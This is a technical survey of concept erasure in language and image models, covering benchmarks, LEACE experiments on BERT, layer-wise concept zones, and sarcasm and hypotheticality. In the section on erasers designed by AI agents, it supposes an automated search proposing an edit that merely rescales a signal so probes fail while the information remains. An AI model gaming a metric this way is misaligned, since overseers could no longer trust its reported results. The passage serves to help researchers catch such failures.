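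These benchmarks don't show that violence itself is especially hard to erase. *EMMA* averages violence with sexual content, self-harm, hate, harassment, illegal activity and shocking content, and gives no separate scores, so the results for violence could be much better or worse than the average. It detects all seven using a nudity detector, a general detector of inappropriate images and an object classifier.

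There is even less evidence on other abstract ideas. Lu and colleagues give violence as an example of an abstract idea that their study does not cover. Saha and colleagues tested only objects and attributes that image-recognition models can verify, and Wang and colleagues chose objects because they have the most mature benchmarks and detectors. The gap exists partly because the erasure of abstract ideas is harder to measure. A classifier can recognise a cat fairly reliably, but people may disagree about whether a picture shows freedom.

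Amara and colleagues report results for a group of sensitive concepts, including sexual content and cultural and safety-related themes. Their combined score is higher when a method erases a concept and its paraphrases while preserving similar concepts. The sensitive group scored lower than the benchmark as a whole in seven of nine comparisons, mostly by less than ten points. In the other two, both with UCE, it scored more than 11 points higher. The sensitive group is therefore not consistently harder, and it doesn't consist only of abstract concepts.

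Violence might be hard to erase because it has so many visual forms, such as a fist fight, a bombed street or a wound. Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on images of cars and boats, although both are concrete objects. This suggests that visual variety could be enough to make current methods fail, even when a concept isn't abstract.

Indirect descriptions are another likely cause. A prompt can describe men brawling in a bar without using the word "violence", and a method that only changes what "violence" refers to will miss it. This also happens with concrete concepts, as the logos show. But the descriptions of unsafe content were also unclear. ChatGPT wrote them under instructions to keep them implicit and indirect. People who had to match each short description to one of five concepts were right 79% of the time for unsafe content and 100% of the time for objects. A harmless picture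 may therefore be a reasonable response to some of these prompts, with or without erasure.

UCE removed only 29% of unsafe content when the prompt named it, which neither vague descriptions nor missing words can explain. Abstractness could matter here, because a word like "harassment" has no typical appearance for an editing method to target. The general detector might also flag pictures for reasons unrelated to the erased category. An erasure of "harassment" would then count as a failure if it left a bloody scene, even one that showed no harassment.

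The evidence so far supports visual variety and indirect wording as explanations more than abstractness, because both also make concrete concepts hard to erase. Isolating the effect of abstractness would require at least separate scores for violence and for a specific form of it, such as a fist fight, with descriptions that people find equally clear.

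## Negation, sentiment and entailment: erasure layer by layer

The image experiments don't compare concepts that differ only in abstractness. A small text experiment comes closer, because it applies one eraser to negation, sentiment and entailment at every layer of BERT. It appears in an appendix to *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), which is mainly about how further training changes a network. In the opening table, all three concepts are low in concreteness and high in a taxonomy, so they differ mainly in distance from surface wording, which is smallest for negation and largest for entailment.

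### One direction at each layer

The negation labels came from a data set published by Jina AI, the sentiment labels from the film reviews in SST-2, and the entailment labels from SNLI, which contains sentence pairs labelled for whether the first implies the second. Each concept had two classes, so LEACE had to remove only one direction (a "rank-1" edit). Billa fitted LEACE separately at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. As a control, Billa replaced LEACE with a random edit of matched size.

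The measure of success was how much closer the two members of a minimal pair moved. "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" have different representations, partly because one sentence is negated. If d is the distance between them before the edit and d′ the distance afterwards, the relative collapse is

$$\Delta_C \;=\; 1 - \frac{d'}{d}.$$

A value of 0.1 means that the pair moved 10% closer together, and a negative value means that it moved further apart.

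| Erased concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sentiment | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Entailment | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The random edits gave values between −0.007 and 0.001, so nearly all these effects are specific to the direction LEACE targeted. The effects are also larger than they look, because if an eraser only deleted one direction, a collapse of 0.099 would mean that direction held about 19% of the squared distance between the pair (1 − 0.901² ≈ 0.19). A random direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space would hold about 0.13% on average. These percentages are rough because LEACE does not simply delete a direction.

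The direction for entailment accounted for less of the distance than those for negation and sentiment at every layer shown. It accounted for almost none at layer 3, perhaps because BERT had not yet compared the two sentences. At layers 3 and 11, negation ranks highest and entailment lowest, as we would predict from how far each concept is from the wording. At layers 6 and 9, sentiment ranks above negation, but by at most 0.004, in one model.

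After LEACE, no linear probe can detect the erased concept in the data used to fit the eraser, whether the collapse is 0.099 or 0.001. These numbers therefore do not measure leakage, and a small collapse does not mean that a linear probe could still detect entailment.

The numbers don't measure the total information about a concept either, because the distance between two sentences also depends on their other differences. A negated sentence and its counterpart may differ by one word. In an entailment data set, "A man plays guitar on stage" might appear with "A man is performing", which follows from it, and with "A man is asleep", which doesn't. The last two sentences differ in topic as well as in label, and removing entailment would leave the difference in topic. Such extra differences could explain some of entailment's low scores. BERT may also spread entailment over several directions,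 or encode it in a way that only nonlinear probes can detect.

### Checks on BERT's behaviour

Billa also used five tasks to test whether each erasure harmed abilities that depend on the erased concept and spared the others. Eight of the 11 checks passed.

One failed check tested whether BERT could fill in "not" or "never" in template sentences. BERT was right 96.3% of the time before negation was erased. Billa argues that the task was too easy to reveal a drop, but a score that high has plenty of room to fall. A more likely explanation is that BERT could still predict the word from the rest of the template without the negation direction.

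In another task, BERT ranked sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other. Erasing negation slightly improved its performance on average across the deeper layers, but erasing it at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%. Billa suggests that the erasure sometimes removes misleading similarities between sentences.

The third failure concerned side effects. The limit for passing was a cosine similarity of 0.95, and Billa reports that erasing entailment went below it at three layers. However, the values given are 0.941, 0.953 and 0.964, so only the first, at layer 3, is below the limit. Erasure at that layer brought pairs only 0.1% closer, so it disturbed the vectors noticeably while removing almost none of the difference between the pairs. This makes early layers look like a poor place to erase entailment.

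Later layers have their own disadvantage if the edited model will be trained further. In Billa's main experiments, representations changed more in layers nearer the output in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs. An eraser fitted near the output is therefore more likely to need refitting after further training.

### The Concept Allocation Zone

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes that a network builds a concept gradually over a span of layers, called its concept allocation zone, and predicts that more abstract concepts have wider zones because they take more steps to construct. The proposal first appeared in May 2026, and Henry withdrew several of its claims in an August revision.

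To locate a zone, Henry takes texts that express a concept, such as credibility, and texts that do not, and records their representations at every layer. The separation at layer l is

$$S(l) \;=\; \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the two groups' average vectors, which LEACE would reduce to zero. The denominator measures how widely the texts scatter around their own group's average. If the averages are 3 apart and the typical scatter is 6, the separation is 0.5.

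S usually has peaks and valleys when plotted against depth. A zone runs from one valley to the next, and its width is the number of layers between them. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, negation has peaks of similar strength at layers 13 and 19. Sentiment is most separable at layer 24 and credibility at layer 45. Negation therefore peaks before sentiment, although erasing negation in Billa's experiment had its largest effect near the end of BERT. These findings don't conflict, because they come from different models and S doesn't measure how much one direction contributes to the distance within a minimal pair.

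Together, a concept's zones cover every layer, so their width depends on how many peaks the detector finds. In GPT-2-XL, it finds only one peak for causation, so that concept's single zone spans all 48 layers. A wide zone may mean that a concept took a long time to form, or only that its curve had no second peak.

Abstractness is the weaker of the two measurements. Henry had planned to use concreteness ratings or depth in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a taxonomy, but instead personally ranked the concepts before looking at their widths. The original prediction classed negation as concrete and trustworthiness as abstract. Negation isn't a physical thing, though, so the ranking seems closer to how far a concept is from the wording of a text than to what psychologists mean by concreteness.

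The first test covered six concepts in 22 models and found a correlation of 0.294 between abstractness and width. Henry calls it exploratory because six concepts are too few. The larger test covered 17 concepts in 45 models, which gives 765 measurements, and found a rank correlation of 0.307. Abstractness accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranking of widths. The reported p-value is very small, but it was calculated as if the 765 measurements were independent, when they share the same 17 concepts and 45 models. Henry therefore asks readers to rely on the size and direction of the correlation instead.

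Some of the texts also failed to isolate their concept. The worst were those for moral valence, one of Henry's examples of an abstract concept. Its pairs contrasted good with bad, and human raters who judged ten of them found none that contrasted text expressing a moral judgement with text that didn't express one. The measured zone is therefore the one for the distinction between good and bad.

Henry reports that none of the framework's seven predictions is confirmed. Three are "not supported" in the main paper:

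- Editing in the middle of a zone suppresses a concept with the least damage to other abilities.
- Different models form the same concepts in roughly the same order.
- Early peaks reflect individual words, and later peaks reflect how words combine.

The prediction about order appeared to be supported in the first version, where the median correlation between each model's order and the consensus was 0.473. A new calculation gave 0.05. Henry rates one of the remaining predictions untestable as stated and another indeterminate, defers a third, and labels the prediction about width exploratory.

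A companion paper with the 17 concepts gives a higher rating, "partially supported", to the predictions about width, order and the best place to edit. But Henry also wrote that paper, and designed the peak detector partly from the data used to test the predictions. No one has yet independently replicated the result on width.

If the result holds, abstract concepts would be harder to erase at a single layer, because later layers in a wide zone could rebuild what an early edit removed. Concept scrubbing would then be safer, because it edits every layer. When a concept had both an early and a late peak, the separating directions at the two peaks were quite different, with average cosine similarities between 0.12 and 0.41. An eraser fitted at one peak would therefore miss most of the separation at the other.

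Evidence from edits gives less support for choosing a layer by its zone. Henry removed the direction between the two groups' averages and measured how far separation fell. This test is partly circular because separation is defined by the difference between those averages. In a pilot that measured next-word predictions instead, edits at the peaks did no better than edits at matched control layers. Model family seemed to matter more than the position of the zone. The choice of layer made little difference to suppression in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, but mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. The two sets of models also differ in age and design, so the reason is unclear.

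### Whether models represent abstract concepts differently

A wider zone would be more plausible if models represented abstract concepts differently from concrete ones. Three studies from 2026 are relevant, although none tested erasure. They also examine the meanings of individual words, such as "justice", rather than labels for whole texts, such as sarcasm.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 language models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 40 words spread evenly over the concreteness ratings, from "belief" at 1.19 to "carpet" at 4.96, and collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each. For each word, they checked whether its occurrences have similar relative positions in different models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching relative depths. If erasure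 works well at one layer of a model, the layer at the same relative depth in another model may therefore be a sensible starting point.

In a second test, Hu and colleagues put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and five others, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" the word. They calculated the shift caused by each of the five prompts by subtracting the word's representation in the neutral prompt from its representation in the other prompt. No single direction explained more than about 15% of the variation in these shifts.

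More abstract words tended to shift at a larger angle from the average shift. Across four models and three depths, the correlation between concreteness and this angle ranged from −0.21 to −0.41, and it was already present a quarter of the way through each model. The distance a word moved had no consistent relationship with its concreteness.

An eraser fitted to abstract words in one kind of prompt might therefore work poorly in another. It would need examples from varied contexts, and perhaps would have to erase more directions to remove what nonlinear probes can detect. But the angle compares each word with all the others under the same prompt, so it does not measure how many directions a single abstract word occupies across prompts.

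In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied what language models associate with abstract words by repeating two psychological experiments on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the first, a model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, internal states and emotion, social content, and associations with other words.

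The language models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The best model's pattern across the words correlated 0.37 with the human pattern, whereas the patterns of two groups of people would correlate an estimated 0.97 with each other. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled humans.

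The gap was far smaller when the researchers asked the models for ratings directly. People had rated 751 nouns on 14 scales such as colour, emotion, morality and time, and the best model's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. So the models can report these aspects of a word's meaning but don't use them as people do in free responses.

Chlapanis and colleagues also searched two Gemma 3 models for sparse-autoencoder features that correlate with the human ratings. For most scales, the best feature's correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. The matches were weaker for space, quantity and time. The researchers suggest this may be because these concepts are more abstract, but emotion and morality are also abstract and were not among the weaker matches. Amplifying a feature made the model produce more properties of the matching kind (14.7% more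 for the social feature), but some features also responded to words outside their category.

This suggests that an abstract word such as "justice" may depend on several features, such as social and emotional ones, and on many links to other words. Erasing it might then require removing more than one direction, and might disturb the words linked to it. This is still a guess, because the main analysis left out concrete words, and a concrete word such as "carpet" may depend on just as many features and links. The experiments also provide little evidence about which layer to edit.

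A comparison with the human brain does separate concrete from abstract. In Kolling and Toneva (2026), *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, the brain data come from scans of seven people listening to stories. One set of predictions of their brain activity used representations from layer 15 of the 32 layers in LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023. Another used SCRIBE, a system that scores each word in context on 65 properties, such as taste, colour and duration. If r² is the share of brain activity that a set of predictions explains, the share that LLaMA (L) and SCRIBE (S) have in common is

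$$C \;=\; r_L^2 + r_S^2 - r_{L+S}^2 .$$

Over the whole brain, LLaMA explained 0.039, SCRIBE explained 0.028, and the two together explained 0.039. The overlap is therefore about 0.028, so LLaMA already contained nearly everything SCRIBE could contribute.

Kolling and Toneva then compared the ten most concrete properties, such as "face" and "taste", with the ten most abstract, such as "cognition" and "benefit". The concrete properties had more in common with LLaMA across the whole brain and in three of four language regions, where at least six of the seven people showed the difference, compared with only four in the fourth region.

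If LLaMA represented abstract properties poorly, the abstract scores should have explained more of the brain activity that LLaMA missed. The researchers expected this, but the effect was not significant in any region. The brain activity that SCRIBE explains is the sum of its common and unique parts, so the abstract properties probably explained less brain activity overall. The cause could be the scans or SCRIBE's scoring rather than LLaMA.

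Even if LLaMA encoded abstract properties more weakly at layer 15, they would not necessarily be harder to erase, since a weak signal leaves less to remove. The study covers only that layer, so it can't show whether another would be better. It also found that properties overlap. Dropping twenty of SCRIBE's properties together reduced the common part by 27%, while the losses from dropping each one alone added up to only 17%, because the remaining properties partly made up for any single one. If LLaMA's representations overlap in the same way, erasing a property thoroughly would also damage the properties it overlaps with. Some of the strongest overlaps involved concrete properties, with a correlation of 0.84 between "speech" and "human" and 0.82 between "landmark" and "scene".

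## Humour, sarcasm and hypotheticality

Humour, sarcasm and hypotheticality are properties of a whole remark or passage, unlike word meanings such as "justice", so an erasure method has to detect them in texts on any subject. All three are abstract, but hypotheticality often has explicit markers, while sarcasm can depend entirely on the situation. Few published studies have measured the erasure of these concepts, so most of the evidence is about how models encode them.

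### Words that mark a hypothetical

"If it had rained, they would have cancelled the match" describes something that did not happen, unlike "It rained, so they cancelled the match". A probe could separate many such pairs just by detecting "if" and "would have".

The words "if" and "would" are unreliable markers of hypotheticality. "Suppose it rains" and "Had it rained" are hypothetical but contain neither word. "She asked if it was raining" contains "if" but reports a real question, and in "As children, we would swim here every day", "would" describes a habit. An eraser fitted only to sentences with "if" and "would have" might remove a grammatical construction and leave other kinds of supposition intact.

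The same problem arises with the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers have used to find and edit knowledge of Harry Potter. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) use two conditions to decide whether a feature matches a human concept. The feature must reliably activate when the input contains the concept, and changing the feature must change that concept in the output.

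A feature that responded only to "would have" would fail the first condition, because it would miss "Suppose it rains". It might still partly meet the second, if amplifying it made the model write conditional sentences. But deleting it might not remove hypotheticals, since the model might have other features for "if" and "suppose".

A feature's name is also only a hypothesis about what it represents. Usually, a second language model reads texts in which the feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual values. This does not test how the feature affects the output. To test that, researchers clamp the feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value while the model runs. In one Anthropic experiment that Ronge and colleagues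 describe, researchers clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum value. When they asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of work on Llama 3.1 8B with openly available autoencoders. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength of the edit and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. The paper's title refers to a coffee feature that activates on coffins, although the two words have little in common except their first letters. Labels can therefore be misleading, and a feature labelled "hypothetical" could similarly be responding to the word "would".

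Training a sparse autoencoder does not force its features to be distinct, so several features could each cover part of hypotheticality. Deleting only the feature whose label fits best would then leave the others in place. An eraser fitted to labelled examples avoids this particular problem, provided the examples include suppositions without the usual markers, such as "if".

### Reading sarcasm from a representation

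"Lovely weather" can be sincere or sarcastic, and only the context shows which. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, found signs that models represent this difference. Their method, Concept Lens, ranks phrases by how well they match a representation. In paired conversations, "humour or irony" ranked much higher when a remark was sarcastic than when the same words were sincere.

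Concept Lens extends an earlier method, J-lens, which ranks single tokens. J-lens uses a matrix J that estimates how a change in the representation at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. It can find the token "black" in a representation but can't tell whether the concept is "black hole" or "black coffee". Concept Lens adds the following steps:

1. Take tokens from several parts of the J-lens ranking as possible first words. Show the model the original text and one of these tokens, and let it complete the phrase.
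2. Put each completed phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it, then states that the capital of France is Paris.
3. Record the representations at the words about France, subtract the usual average for each position, and combine the results into one vector, v. Since the sentence about France never changes, what remains should come from the phrase.
4. If necessary, convert v to the layer under study. Then compare its direction with that of the original representation, h.

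The score for a phrase is

$$G(h) \;=\; m\,\big\langle \operatorname{unit}(N(Jv)),\ N(Jh)\big\rangle .$$

N is the normalisation the model applies after its last layer, "unit" scales a vector to length one, and m is a constant that puts phrases and single tokens on the same scale.

Suppose the normalised vectors have two numbers, with "humour or irony" pointing along (1, 0) and "good weather" along (0, 1). If "Lovely weather" produces (0.9, 0.4) during a storm, "humour or irony" scores 0.9 and "good weather" scores 0.4, before multiplying by m. If the same words produce (0.1, 1) on a sunny day, "humour or irony" scores 0.1 and "good weather" scores 1.

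Gong and colleagues tested Concept Lens on 2,400 texts that referred to a concept only indirectly, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of the texts on average when the method started from J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from a related method, R-lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most failures happened because the model had not generated the phrase as a candidate. If "sarcasm" disappeared from a Concept Lens ranking after an erasure, that would be weak evidence that the erasure had worked, and a newly trained probe would still be needed to check.

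The researchers also replaced one concept's vector with another's while the model was running, and the answers shifted towards those associated with the replacement. This suggests that the vectors generally affect the model's computation, but it doesn't show whether removing the vector for "humour or irony" would stop a model from recognising sarcasm. The phrase "humour or irony" is also ambiguous, because it could describe both a cheerful joke and a bitter sarcastic remark.

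For the paired conversations, an eraser has to be applied at a layer where the model has already combined the remark with its context. In earlier layers, the representation of "Lovely weather" may contain little about sarcasm. An eraser there would remove almost nothing, as with entailment at layer 3 of BERT, and later layers could still compute whether the remark is sarcastic.

In another example, Gong and colleagues gave a model two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. Concept Lens detected "youngest person" in the model's representation of the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" in its representation of the contradictory one. Sarcasm also involves a clash, between what someone says and what is evidently true. If an edited model took a sarcastic remark literally in its reply, its representation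 could still contain that clash.

### Sarcasm and sentiment

Positive words usually express approval, but in a sarcastic remark they express disapproval. A researcher who tracked only wording and approval would therefore find cases that contradict the usual pattern. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure for detecting hidden concepts that cause such contradictions.

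One example is a traveller who knows only two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean can get closer to both. Changes in depth, the missing concept, make the two distances rise or fall together instead of in opposite directions.

To find such a concept in a model, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of two known concepts, r and l, with that of a feature j from a sparse autoencoder. If Z is the similarity between the known concepts and S is the similarity between a known concept and the feature, the three are frustrated when

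$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \;\neq\; \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj}).$$

Sarcasm could easily fit this definition. Suppose positive wording and approval have a similarity of 0.3, and a sarcasm feature has a similarity of 0.5 with positive wording and −0.4 with approval. The product of the sarcasm feature's two similarities is −0.2, which has the opposite sign to 0.3. The strength of the frustration is the absolute value of this product, 0.2.

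The similarities are not ordinary angles between directions. Parisini and colleagues first train a small nonlinear classifier on a task. They then give more weight to directions that affect its output, using the matrix

$$\bar F \;=\; \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top}$$

over inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. Here p is the probability the classifier assigns to one of the two answers, and g is the direction in which its score rises fastest.

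At any single input, this matrix measures change along only one direction, so all similarities are 1 or −1 and their signs are always consistent. Frustration can therefore appear only if the classifier responds to different directions for different inputs, which a linear classifier never does. Sarcasm plausibly makes an approval classifier respond this way, because "lovely" should raise the score on a sunny day and lower it in a storm.

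In 50 simulations based on the traveller, the weighted measure was significantly higher for a round Earth, where depth affects both distances, than for a flat one, where it affects neither. A version using ordinary similarities did not detect the difference. Parisini and colleagues also report detecting frustration in language and vision tasks. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model changed the relationships among the concepts it had already learned.

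Removing a concept might also change such relationships. After sarcasm is erased, a model may classify "Lovely weather", said in a storm, as praise. This change follows directly from successful erasure, because the model has only the literal meaning left to use. If the model also becomes worse at classifying the sentiment of sincere remarks, the eraser has damaged more than the model's representation of sarcasm. An average over sarcastic and sincere text would mix the two effects.

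### Humour in different kinds of text

Humour varies in how much it depends on wording. A pun depends on a word with two meanings, while satire may depend on knowing what a politician said last week. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) lists humour understanding, common sense and causal understanding among eleven broad reasoning skills that its 23 language tasks require. That kind of humour is very different from the funny single words in the opening section.

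An eraser for "humour" could therefore remove different things depending on the examples used to fit it. If the funny texts were puns and the others were news reports, it might remove information about ambiguous words or informal style. If both groups consisted of two-line dialogues and only the last line determined whether they were funny, fewer unrelated differences would separate the groups. But the signal would then be weaker, and the representation would also contain the subject, the speakers and the tone.

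MIT News describes a method from MIT and the University of California San Diego that tests whether a language model contains abstract concepts such as moods and personalities, and finds connections that encode them. Locating a concept helps with erasing it, but the connections that encode a humorous mood may also encode cheerfulness or informality.

Humour is especially hard to separate from sarcasm, because many sarcastic remarks are meant to be funny. The two concepts will therefore be correlated in most collections of text, and erasing one will remove part of the other. To find out how much of this overlap comes from the data, a researcher would need jokes that aren't sarcastic and sarcastic remarks that nobody finds funny.

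### What a sarcasm label records

Readers often disagree about whether a written remark is sarcastic, because they can't hear a tone of voice or know what the writer was thinking. The Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC) avoids this problem by using the writers' own labels, the "/s" that Reddit users sometimes put at the end of a sarcastic comment. Experimenters have to delete this tag from the text first, or a probe could detect the tag instead of sarcasm.

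The tag is better than a stranger's guess because it records what the writer intended, but many writers don't use it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are sarcastic and their writers tag 60 of them. The other 40 then count as sincere, so about 4% of the 940 untagged comments are mislabelled.

If writers omitted the tag at random, LEACE would still remove the right direction, given enough data. The 40 mislabelled comments move the average of the "sincere" group slightly towards the sarcastic average, but the line between the two averages keeps its direction. Making the averages of tagged and untagged comments equal would therefore also make the averages of truly sarcastic and sincere comments equal.

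Writers are unlikely to omit "/s" at random, since they have more reason to add it when readers might take a comment literally than when the sarcasm is obvious. The most blatantly sarcastic comments may therefore be underrepresented among tagged comments. An eraser fitted to these tags would equalise the average representations of tagged and untagged comments, but the blatantly sarcastic comments could still be distinguishable from sincere ones.

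Missing context can also make erasure results misleading. A comment such as "What a surprise" may be sarcastic only as a reply to a particular post. If the model is given only the comment, its representation may contain little information about sarcasm. A probe will then do poorly even before erasure, so a low score afterwards won't show that the erasure worked.

A probe can also score well without detecting the concept it is meant to find. Kazemi and colleagues describe an older test of geometric reasoning in which the answer was "triangle" whenever a drawing command contained exactly three line segments, so a model could answer correctly by counting them. Sarcastic comments might offer similar shortcuts, such as exaggerated praise or stock openings like "Oh, great". An eraser fitted to those comments could remove exaggeration but leave understated sarcasm in place, and a test on similar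 comments would not reveal the failure.

### Erasers designed by AI agents

People designed all the erasers described so far, but *EvoMU* (2026) automates part of this work for unlearning. A language model proposes loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, and how much to train with each. The system uses each proposal to fine-tune a model on some data to forget and some to retain, then measures forgetting and general usefulness. It gives the best proposals and their scores back to the language model, which changes their structure or coefficients to produce the next generation. *EvoMU* reports that the resulting loss functions match or outperform those designed by humans.

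The research group d_model asked AI agents, trained on its own data, to invent methods of erasing concepts from neural representations. The methods had to outperform existing ones under the same experimental constraints. In a summary of the study, the group claims that its new methods beat LEACE against nonlinear probes and change as little else in the representations. The group doesn't claim any difference between concrete and abstract concepts in the summary.

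Beating LEACE at this is a modest achievement, since MANCE++ and Obliviator already beat it by a wide margin. Outperforming those two would be a harder test of the agents.

If "just as surgical" refers to the size of the edit, the agents' methods must use a more flexible kind of edit than LEACE, which already makes the smallest edit of its form. If it refers to the accuracy of probes for control concepts, the methods don't need a more flexible edit, but the result depends on which controls are chosen.

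LEACE falls short for different reasons with different concepts, so the agents' task has no single obvious solution. In the earlier comparison of three text concepts, removing the largest differences in covariance (which quadratic LEACE also targets) eliminated nearly all the leakage that LEACE had left for sycophancy, but only about a quarter of it for gender. An agent that tested its ideas only on sycophancy might conclude that differences in covariance explain nearly all the leakage LEACE leaves.

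Automated searches can also find edits that score well without erasing the concept. Suppose one number in a vector is 1 for sarcastic remarks and −1 for sincere ones, and an agent proposes dividing it by 10,000. This removes no information, since multiplying by 10,000 restores the original number. But a probe trained for a fixed number of small steps may fail to detect such a small signal, while control probes that use other numbers work as before. The edit would then appear to erase sarcasm completely and leave other concepts intact. Rescaling the edited vectors before training the probe would reveal that the information is still there.

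Even without such tricks, when there are many candidate methods, some will do well by chance. The final comparison should therefore use data, and preferably concepts, that the agents did not see during the search. This is especially important for sarcasm, because an agent could fit its method to the habits of one group of commenters.

The d_model group sees erasure as a test of how well its agents understand a model's internals. Its broader strategy is to turn interpretability research into problems with numerical scores, let agents attempt them, and turn their failures into new problems. It concludes that agents can do good research on model internals when they have a good quantitative target. So far, the evidence for this is the group's own account. The group has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells training data for AI agents. It appears to be dmodel.ai, a private lab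 co-founded by Tondwalkar, who previously worked at Google Brain and OpenAI.

### What the encoding predicts

A simplified representation shows why hypotheticality and sarcasm might respond differently to the same eraser. Suppose the vector for a remark contains three numbers:

- w is 1 if the wording is positive and −1 if it is negative.
- s is 1 if the situation is good and −1 if it is bad.
- h is 1 if the remark is hypothetical and −1 if it is factual.

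The table shows the effect of LEACE for hypotheticality and two definitions of sarcasm when all eight combinations are equally common. Leakage is the information, in bits, that an ideal nonlinear probe can still extract. The last column gives a probe's highest possible accuracy at telling positive from negative wording.

| Erased concept | What LEACE removes | Leakage before | Leakage after | Accuracy on wording after |
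|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheticality | h | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Sarcasm as any mismatch between wording and situation | nothing | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sarcasm as praise for something bad | the difference between w and s | 0.81 | 0.31 | 75% |

Hypotheticality has its own number, so LEACE can delete it without affecting anything else. If sarcasm is any mismatch between the first two numbers, w and s, then they form the four-cluster pattern from the opening section, with the sarcastic remarks in two opposite corners. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a nonlinear probe can still identify every sarcastic remark by comparing the two numbers.

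If only praise for something bad counts as sarcastic, the averages of w and s do differ between sarcastic and sincere remarks. LEACE then replaces both w and s with their average, (w + s)/2. When wording and situation match, this value is 1 or −1, and all of those remarks are sincere. When they don't match, it is 0, and half of those remarks are sarcastic. A probe's best accuracy is 75%, the same as always guessing "sincere", so a test based on accuracy alone would miss this leakage. The edit also damages information about the wording, since a value of 0 could come from positive words about a bad situation or negative words about a good one.

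A better nonlinear eraser could remove the remaining leakage, but it would still lose other information. Anyone who knows what a person said and what the situation was can work out whether the two clash, so an eraser that hides the clash must hide some information about the wording, the situation or both. Erasing hypotheticality in this example doesn't require such a loss.

Real models probably encode sarcasm more directly than this. The Concept Lens result suggests that some layers have a direction for "humour or irony", which LEACE could remove. But if the same vectors also describe the wording and the situation, a nonlinear probe or a later layer of the model could still infer the sarcasm from them. Scrubbing every layer with LEACE would remove each new direction as it appeared, but not the information the model uses to compute it.

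Real hypotheticals are also more complicated than h. "Would have" often signals that something did not happen, so erasing hypotheticality could damage information about negation and tense. Some passages mark a supposition only once, as in "Imagine a city without cars. Children play in the street." The second sentence contains no marker, so the hypotheticality in its representation has to come from the context, as sarcasm would.

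In sentences with explicit markers such as "would have", the encoding suggests that hypotheticality should be easier to erase than sarcasm, although both are abstract. This is an inference and has not been measured. LEACE can stop linear probes from detecting either concept, so the difference should appear in how much other information an eraser must remove to stop nonlinear probes. The prediction would be wrong if hiding these markers from probes damaged information about tense and negation more than hiding sarcasm damaged information about sentiment.

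## How to test whether abstraction makes erasure harder

Testing whether sarcasm is harder to erase than hypotheticality requires a score that is comparable between the two concepts. A probe's raw accuracy after erasure is not comparable, because some concepts were easier to detect than others before erasure.

### The share of a concept that remains

Take an invented example in which both concepts have two equally common labels, so that guessing is 50% accurate. An eraser lowers a new gender probe's accuracy from 99% to 60%, and a new sarcasm probe's from 75% to 58%. By raw leakage, sarcasm is better erased, at 8 points above chance compared with 10. But the gender probe started 49 points above chance and the sarcasm probe only 25. Normalised leakage is the share of that lead which survives:

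$$R \;=\; \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

For gender, R is 10/49, or about 20%. For sarcasm it is 8/25, or 32%, so by this measure sarcasm is worse erased.

Published rankings don't always make this correction. Saha and colleagues rank objects by how often the edited image generator still draws them, so "fork" counts as easy for UCE to erase because its score is 9.5%, compared with an average of 30.0%. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* does divide each score by its value before the edit, so that subjects can be compared. Division alone is not enough for multiple-choice questions, however. A model that falls from 80% to 25% on four-option questions is only guessing, but we would wrongly conclude from 25/80 that 31% of its knowledge remained.

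R is unreliable when a probe could barely detect the concept before erasure. If erasure lowers the probe's accuracy from 53% to 51%, R is 33%, but with 1,000 test examples the standard error of R is about 55 percentage points. Scores for described celebrities in *EMMA* have the same weakness, because the unedited image generators rarely drew the right person. A benchmark should set a minimum accuracy before erasure, such as 70% for two balanced labels, and report both accuracies alongside R.

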